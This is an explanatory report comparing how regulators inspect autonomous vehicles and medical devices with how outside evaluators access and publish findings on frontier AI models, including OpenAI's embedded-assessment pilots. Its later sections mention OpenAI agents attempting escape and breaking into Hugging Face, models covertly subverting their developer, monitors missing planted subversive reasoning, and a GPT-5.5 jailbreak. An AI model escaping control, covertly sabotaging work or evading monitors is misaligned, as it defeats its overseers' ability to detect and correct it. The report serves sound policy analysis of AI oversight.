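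Permit files can contain much more than crash reports. In January 2022, after someone requested Waymo's file under California's public-records law, Waymo sued the DMV to keep parts of it secret. The disputed passages included how Waymo's cars handle certain road conditions and how the company analyses collisions. Waymo argued that disclosure would help its rivals and discourage companies from sharing information with regulators. The following month, a judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret. The DMV could still review the whole file, but outsiders could not check whether that review had been thorough.

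In the European Union and other countries that apply UN vehicle rules, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. For automated driving, inspectors audit the maker's safety management system, the procedures for finding and dealing with hazards throughout a vehicle's life. They also examine the maker's case that the design is safe, then test the vehicle on tracks and roads and check how it responds to faults. After approval, the maker must monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems. The audits partly guard against makers designing a car to pass a known test, as Volkswagen did.

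The UN rules on automated lane keeping also offer a practical way to protect secrets. The maker hands over a formal description of the system but keeps its most confidential analyses. Inspectors can read those analyses at the maker's premises, and the maker must preserve them for years after production ends.

| Regime | Approval of automated driving before use | What the authority can see | What the public can see |
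|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | None; makers certify that vehicles meet existing standards | Full crash reports, and further records if it investigates | Crash reports, often redacted; mileage if the company publishes it |
| California | State permits | Permit files, crash reports and answers to its questions | Crash reports and redacted parts of permit files |
| EU and UN type approval | Approval of each vehicle type | Design documents, confidential analyses, company procedures and its own test results | Little beyond the fact of approval |

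Type approval gives the authority the most outside-the-box information, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works for driverless cars. For now, Europe has stronger checks on how the cars' makers work, but the US has far better public evidence of how the cars perform. No European fleet has anything like Waymo's mileage, so nobody can say whether audited cars crash less often. Waymo's planned launch in Munich could eventually allow a comparison.

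### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, showed how a maker can mislead regulators while giving them genuine evidence. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

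Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended at the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The staff had decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about. The company's public statement said truthfully that the car had braked hard to reduce the impact, but it also left out the dragging.

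The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video about ten days after the crash. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and it later paid three penalties:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, under an order that also required closer reporting
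- $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of that size. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars from the roads, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues count the crash as one of two that were each enough to shut down a driverless programme, along with an Uber test car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018.

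The officials might have avoided the problem by deciding beforehand what Cruise had to give them, such as the complete recording from a minute before the crash until someone moved the car. Instead, they attended a presentation in which Cruise chose what to explain. AI evaluators who receive transcripts selected by the developer are in the same position, even if every transcript is genuine. It would be safer for them to ask for all the logs from a period they choose and check those against another source, as the DMV could when a second agency told it about the dragging.

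### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Autonomous vehicles and frontier AI share some testing difficulties. Rare harms take an impractical number of trials to rule out, and makers control most of the evidence. Updates also undermine old results. Waymo built up its 271.3 million miles over years of software changes, and it has begun driving its sixth-generation system in a new vehicle with a specialist on board. In response, Waymo assesses each release before deployment and uses the crash record to check whether its assessments were sound. AI developers could use records of actual use in the same way, though they replace their models so often that each would have a short history.

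The conditions in which a car operates are much easier to describe than those in which a general-purpose AI model is used. Waymo can limit its service to streets it has mapped, and a test can include those streets in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why the proportions matter, using the example of a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cat pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%. With dogs and cats in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Traffic records allow a similar correction for cars. A general-purpose AI model isn't limited in this way, and only its developer knows much about how people use it. Some users will also search for the requests that cause the most harm, whereas few people on the road try to make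 a Waymo crash.

Miles also make comparison easier. The IIHS study compared Waymo's 50 million miles with 222 billion driven by people in the same areas. Measuring an AI model's use is harder, because one request may produce a sentence and another may start an agent that works for days. A harm rate per request would count both equally. There is also no good human rate to compare with for many of the harms that worry AI evaluators, such as an agent secretly sabotaging its employer's research.

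A serious road crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and often an injured person or a police report, so a company that omits it from its records risks being caught. Harm from an AI model can be much less visible. The victim of a fraudulent email may never learn that a model wrote it. Code sabotaged by a model may fail months later with nothing to connect the failure to the model. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI did not. If Hugging Face had also missed it, a count of known incidents would have made the agents look safer than they were.

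Road crashes also rarely harm more than a few people at a time, so regulators can let a small fleet carry passengers, watch what happens and suspend it if the results are bad, much as Kalra and Paddock recommended. This would be a poor way to find out whether an AI model could help someone start a pandemic, because the first failure might kill more people than decades of road crashes.

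## How are medical devices checked while their makers keep secrets?

Before a company can sell a pacemaker in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how the device works, how the factory makes it and how it performed in patients. The FDA keeps the commercially valuable parts of this file secret and publishes a summary of the evidence. Doctors and patients have to trust that officials reviewed the rest properly.

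Under *Confidentiality of data and information*, a rule in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), the FDA normally won't even disclose that a company has applied to test a device on patients. A related rule, *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file*, covers applications to sell the riskiest devices and sets out what the public can see once the FDA has approved or rejected one.

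| Part of the file | What the public can see after the decision |
|---|---|
| Evidence of safety and effectiveness | A detailed summary |
| Study protocols | The protocol, unless it is a trade secret or commercially confidential |
| Complaints and reports of harm | The reports, without trade secrets or private details |
| Manufacturing methods and quality control | Nothing that is not already public |

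Trial data normally stay confidential while the device remains approved, so outsiders can criticise a trial's design but usually can't reanalyse its results.

Some of the secrets belong to suppliers. A company that makes a plastic for implants can send the formula to the FDA in a master file. The device maker refers to the file in its own application without reading it, so the FDA may know more about the device than the company that sells it.

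### Two routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually need no review. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which works roughly as follows:

1. The company tests the device in the laboratory and then in patients.
2. It sends the FDA the results, along with design and manufacturing information.
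3. FDA reviewers examine the file, ask for anything missing and sometimes consult outside experts. They have 180 days but generally take longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*.
4. Inspectors usually visit the factory to check that it can make the device as described.
5. The FDA approves or rejects the device and publishes its summary. It may also require further studies after sale.

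Most class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Laboratory tests and a technical description are often enough. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 2,825 clearances and 31 premarket approvals a year between 2008 and 2017.

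A cleared device can become the predicate for the next one, so small changes can add up to a very different design. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of surgical meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. The study traced 97% of them to six devices from before 1976 and linked 16% to predicates that had been recalled. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended phasing out this clearance route, but it is still the usual one.

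Premarket approval rests on stronger evidence, though the trials behind it are often weak. Dubin and colleagues cite research finding that only 27% of the studies supporting approvals of cardiovascular devices were randomised and 14% were blinded in any way. Even a good trial is largely an input-output test, in which doctors use the device and record what happens to patients. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 300 patients has a given complication can rule out only rates above about 1%.

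A trial also tests only the devices its patients received. To make sure later units match them, the FDA requires a quality system, a set of procedures for controlling design, suppliers, production and complaints. Since February 2026, its rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The change ended an exemption that had kept companies' internal audit reports out of routine FDA inspections.

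### What the FDA asks about software

Every copy of a program is identical, so checks on software focus on its design and later changes. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. The enhanced level applies if a software fault would probably put someone at risk of death or serious injury. FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2023) places a forehead thermometer at the basic level and a hospital ventilator at the enhanced level.

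| Record | Thermometer (basic) | Ventilator (enhanced) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis, software requirements and architecture diagrams | Submitted | Submitted |
| Tests of the complete system | Full results | Full results |
| Known bugs that the maker has not fixed | Listed, with their effect on safety | Listed, with their effect on safety |
| Detailed software design | Kept by the maker | Submitted |
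| Tests of separate parts and of how they work together | Summary | Full results |
| Source code | Not on the list | Not on the list |

The FDA can ask for more in either case. If the software uses machine learning, the agency also asks what data the maker trained it on, how, when and where the data were collected, and what the maker did about bias.

A law passed in December 2022 also lets a maker get the FDA's approval for changes to a device before making them. For example, a company might plan to use images from new scanners to retrain a program that reads X-rays. It describes the changes, their risks and the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release versions that follow it without a new application. This is a sensible way to keep an approval valid while the product changes, but it works only for changes that the maker can predict and test.

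### The Therac-25's good record

Accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), partly shaped the FDA's present approach to software. The machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that its software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had used the machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the centre's first accident.

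The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment, and a metal filter absorbed much of the energy. If the machine produced the stronger beam without the filter in its path, the patient would get a huge dose.

In March 1986 the operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units requested. Such pauses were common, so she pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months after the treatment, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The sensors had recorded a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed them.

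Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and it fatally overdosed another patient that month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then reproduced the fault by having her make the correction at her usual speed. If she finished editing within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, the software could fail to register the change, and the engineers had probably typed too slowly to trigger this.

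AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no reason. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* recounts that a later analysis assumed the software would fail once in 10,000 hours, based on its past performance. AECL had told users that by 2,700 hours of software testing it meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures in that time, the rule of three would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 900 hours.

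An older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error but had never hurt anyone. It had hardware interlocks, physical safety devices that stopped the beam when the settings were wrong. AECL had left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses this case to argue against assuming that extensively used software must be safe. The Therac-20's record was good evidence about the software's safety with interlocks but very poor evidence about its safety without them.

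More testing of the usual kind would probably not have helped, because, as Leveson argues, the software's design made the known errors hard to find with standard methods. But an analyst could have seen the danger without finding them. When makers can't estimate how often software will fail, the FDA now advises them to assume that it will and then consider what would happen. Making that assumption about the Therac-25 would have drawn attention to its missing interlocks.

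### When the FDA reads source code

The FDA sometimes looks at source code, often because a type of device has already caused harm. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into the body, are the best example. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counts 87 pump recalls and about 56,000 reports of adverse events, including deaths, between 2005 and 2009. One pump had a fault called key bounce, which sometimes registered a single keystroke as two, so a nurse who entered a dose of 10 could have set the pump to 100.

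The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design, and offered to examine makers' code before they applied for clearance, though makers could refuse. The agency's experts used static analysis, in which a computer traces the possible paths through a program without running it. This can reveal, for example, that the program will sometimes write data into memory that another part of it is using. A pump with this fault may still work perfectly in thousands of tests if none of them follows the path that triggers it.

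According to FDA software researchers, the usual checks were not enough because a review of how a company develops software provides only indirect evidence about the software itself, and nobody can exhaustively test a complete system unless it is very simple. Static analysis would also miss some problems, such as nurses misreading a patient's weight because the screen doesn't show whether it is in pounds or kilograms.

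Analysts also examine code after serious failures. The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Software Forensics Lab* describes an FDA laboratory that looks for the causes of the most troubling failures, and reports that the agency hoped makers would pay to prevent such faults before selling their devices.

For infusion pumps, the FDA also began asking for a safety case that links each design hazard to a protection and evidence that it works. It inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and warned that it might inspect a factory before clearing a new pump. In a trial with 30 applications, the safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawals, with no significant change in review time, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. The agency also saw better inspection results. These process results are encouraging, but they don't show that the new pumps harmed fewer patients.

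### Europe's private certifiers

In the European Union, the maker of a medium- or high-risk device hires a notified body to check it. Most notified bodies are private firms. National authorities appoint and supervise them, but the maker chooses one and pays its fees. A notified body can read confidential records, much as the FDA can.

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed how little such a check could involve. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about each visit in advance, and TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

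Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 after PIP became insolvent. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved silicone. A laboratory could also have tested a few finished implants without access to PIP's secrets.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. This left a serious gap, because a body that didn't look for such evidence was unlikely to find any.

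The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, a Toulon court had found TÜV liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, but an appeal court reversed this in 2015. France's highest court sent the case back, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

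Meanwhile, an EU regulation adopted in 2017 had introduced unannounced visits at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. This closes much of the gap that PIP exploited, since a company can't easily prepare for a visit it doesn't expect. But the maker still chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason not to be too demanding.

### How often problems appear after approval

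Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that entered the US market between 2008 and 2017, and counted how many their makers later recalled. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as withdrawing it. The most serious kind, class I, covers faults that have a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
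| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The devices that went through the stricter review were much more likely to be recalled. This doesn't mean that the review made them worse, since they were riskier to begin with and the FDA more often required makers to keep studying them after sale, which makes faults easier to find. The recalls do show that, even under the stricter review, the FDA regularly approves devices that later need correcting.

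Earlier studies seemed to show the opposite because most recalls involve devices cleared through 510(k), the easier route, which nearly all devices take. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on US and European rules, cites a finding that 71% of the most serious US recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved 510(k) devices, but about 99% of the devices Dubin and colleagues counted came to market that way. In the newest figures, from Dhawan and colleagues, makers had recalled 11% of the 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, after a median of 9.6 years.

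Not every recall means that reviewers missed something. In 2024 Ethicon recalled surgical sutures because a packaging machine had made holes in the pouches, so the sutures might not have been sterile. No earlier review of the design could have caught the holes. Another company recalled a laser because its console lacked a required warning label.

Other faults come from the design but take years to appear. In 2019 Allergan recalled a tissue expander, a temporary implant that stretches the skin, because its textured surface was associated with a rare cancer of the immune system. The recall notice listed about 4 million units. A trial with a few hundred patients would have been very unlikely to detect a cancer this rare, even if the trial had lasted long enough for cases to appear.

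Changes to a device after approval can also introduce faults. Makers submit these changes to the FDA as supplements, often with weak clinical evidence or none. In studies that Dubin and colleagues cite, the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50. Medtronic introduced its Sprint Fidelis lead, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, through a supplement and later had to recall it. The FDA's database lists the recall under the original device, although the fault came from the change.

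The FDA relies heavily on reports from makers and hospitals to find such problems. US makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days, and the public can search many of the reports. The FDA warns that the reports may be inaccurate or incomplete. They also rarely include how many people used a device without trouble, so the FDA can use them to spot a possible problem but not to calculate a reliable rate of harm.

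People also can't report a harm until they connect it to the device. After the first Therac-25 accident in Tyler, a doctor suspected an electric shock, and the hospital kept treating patients with the machine for the rest of the day. The hospital's physicist says that when he asked AECL about other overdoses, it told him it knew of none. AECL already knew of a suspected overdose seven months earlier in Hamilton, Ontario.

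## How much do AI evaluators see and publish, compared with vehicle and device inspectors?

The law requires pacemaker manufacturers to show the FDA their confidential records. For the most part, outside evaluators of AI models see only what the developer agrees to show them and publish only what it agrees to release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access that employees have. The agreements OpenAI signed two months later give evaluators much more than black-box access, but less than was promised.

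### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this by demanding documents, appointing independent experts to examine a model, and requesting access to it, including its source code. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act itself does not require companies to hire outside evaluators.

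The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 commits them to having independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.

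Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators need, including activations, gradients, output probabilities, chains of thought, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time, whereas Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. However, developers need to provide much of this only "as appropriate", and they are the first to judge what is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues interpret the minimum as AL1, which includes neither activations nor gradients. Signatories send full safety reports to the Commission's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, much as device makers do with the FDA.

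State laws in the US are binding but require little outside checking. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must describe third-party evaluators' role, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. Developers may redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

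Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that an Illinois bill would go further by adding checks on whether companies comply with their own safety policies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, had endorsed the bill. These checks would catch a developer that violated its policy, but would not address whether the policy was strict enough.

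The White House Accord covers more of the leading US companies but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made four commitments in September 2026 and agreed dates for them in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract in December, even if the auditor sees very little.

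| Rules | Binding? | Outside evaluators | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission may appoint experts | The Commission may request access, including source code |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the Act | Expected, with two exceptions | Listed in some detail, "as appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Optional; developers disclose their role | Not specified |
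| White House Accord | No | One auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Not specified in the deadlines |

### The September pledges

The break-in at Hugging Face made developers more willing to give outsiders access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

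Neither phrase has a settled meaning, so evaluators tried to supply one. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
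- unhampered access to the board
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and perspectives

Four days later, on 22 September, OpenAI published its own principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether teams had kept to the conditions in them and whether training rewarded deception. It expected to divide this work among several assessors by expertise. It offered grey-box access for tests of its safeguards. Developers would have time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and could ask for redactions.

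This was already narrower than Altman's promise. Employees can notice a problem outside their own job, but an assessor who sees only one part of the company is much less likely to. Still, evaluators had their own reasons to organise the work around particular claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. Apollo warns that this work might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

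### October's negotiations and firings

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. The power to approve reports may be stronger than the power to cut them, because a company could use it to withhold an entire report.

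OpenAI had fired three safety researchers a few days earlier. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI handled the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. They said OpenAI had until then encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations.

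Public evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired them. But an embedded evaluator needs staff to point out what the documents omit, and staff who fear for their jobs will disclose less, even if the fear is mistaken.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo, METR and Transluce evaluate AI models, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

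| Organisation | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
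| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety-case documents |

An evaluator with such training and monitoring records might have noticed the first escape attempt weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Within its assigned run, METR can also set its own priorities and keep revising its searches and experiments, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed to a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

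The four pilots are not all audits. Goodfire will publish some results, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable to OpenAI, but the public should not count it as an independent assessment of the company.

Transluce published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI starting in early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can use some of their own tools and evaluations, and can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

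Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo's evaluators can talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Korbak concluded that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

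OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing safety claims.

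The pilots meet some of the Forum's conditions. OpenAI brought in several organisations with different specialities, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, these organisations clearly don't have the access an internal assessor would have. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to keep, since it calls only for an external auditor.

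### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's pilot less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing.

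OpenAI had some discretion under its November announcement, in which it promised "selected" models and "relevant" data, and only for the first stage. But the same list included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which are hard to fit into one part of one model's training. If Meinke described OpenAI's position accurately, the company had narrowed its offer. Chen's reported reply doesn't specify what access OpenAI intended, so outsiders can't yet judge whether Meinke was right.

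Data from one part of one model's training would give Apollo no evidence about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, one of the four things it set out to check. Apollo could check the claim that training did not reward subversion only for the part it saw. If training had ten parts, one of them rewarded subversion, and Apollo saw one part chosen at random, it would have a nine-in-ten chance of missing the problem, however well it did its work. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims.

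Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, presumably because a limited pilot could lead to a better one. When the disagreement came, Apollo had no regulator to appeal to, so it could only negotiate, complain in public or leave. Chen's irritation suggests that a public complaint puts some pressure on a developer, but an evaluator that complains risks damaging the relationship it needs for future access.

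### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and whether monitors could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar requests about intellectual property and other non-public information.

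The ban on redacting a finding for being unfavourable helps only partly, because confidential details can still be redacted. If Apollo were to plant examples of subversive reasoning in OpenAI's records and the monitors missed 40% of them, OpenAI could not object to the conclusion that its monitors are weak, but it could object to the figure and to a description of the examples, since both are confidential. Readers would then learn that Apollo thinks the monitors are weak but not how weak, and other researchers could not check the method.

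Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule helps keep employees' mistakes and rumours out of published findings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that could embarrass it. Under a similar rule, an evaluator inside Cruise who heard from an employee that a car had dragged a pedestrian would have needed the company's confirmation, or the full video, before publishing it.

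If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. Transluce has negotiated similar permissions and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

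These rights make it harder for a developer to pass off a shallow assessment as a deep one. If a report says that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements about monitoring, a careful reader will trust the monitoring less, but still won't know whether the statements concerned a trivial bug or a monitor that nobody had switched on.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found misbehaviour in a prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee oversees the company, but its members sit on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. Disputes about redactions and access go to OpenAI staff, then to executives and the same committee, so the agreed procedure involves no outside body.

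Anthropic's arrangements give evaluators no more freedom to publish than OpenAI's do. Its terms for METR's October assessment were similar to those Apollo negotiated with OpenAI, and Anthropic used them to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Apollo and Transluce have not yet published their reports, so it is too early to say whether OpenAI will redact as heavily.

### How much secrecy is justified?

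Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that a person could pass on in a few sentences, such as a detail of a training algorithm. Developers can use technical controls to stop an evaluator from copying a large dataset, but they have to rely on non-disclosure agreements to protect details that an evaluator can remember.

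Publication can also create risks unrelated to profit. Describing behaviour that a monitor misses could help someone evade the monitor, so it is reasonable to allow time to fix the flaw before publication. Anthropic's worry that METR's evidence could speed up other developers is partly commercial, but faster progress everywhere would also leave less time for safety work.

Apollo points out that financial auditors routinely see confidential information about companies, chip factories handle rival customers' designs, and security firms get privileged access to critical code. These precedents from other industries are a strong argument for letting evaluators see more. They are a weaker argument for letting evaluators publish more, because a financial auditor publishes an opinion but keeps the client's accounts confidential. Investors can rely on that opinion partly because auditors follow common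 standards, and OpenAI says such standards do not yet exist for embedded evaluations.

The first argument against secrecy concerns developers' incentives. Apollo argues that a developer has commercial reasons to look for faults that make its product worse, but little reason to look for scheming that customers would never notice. Even a developer that looked carefully could not convince others with an assurance alone. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is an example. UK AISI found a jailbreak in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

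OpenAI and AISI could have solved this without publishing the jailbreak, if OpenAI had given AISI the final configuration and enough time to test it, and AISI had then announced whether its attacks still worked. In cases like this one, the need to protect secrets is no reason to keep an evaluator out, and the evaluator can publish a short verdict without revealing them.

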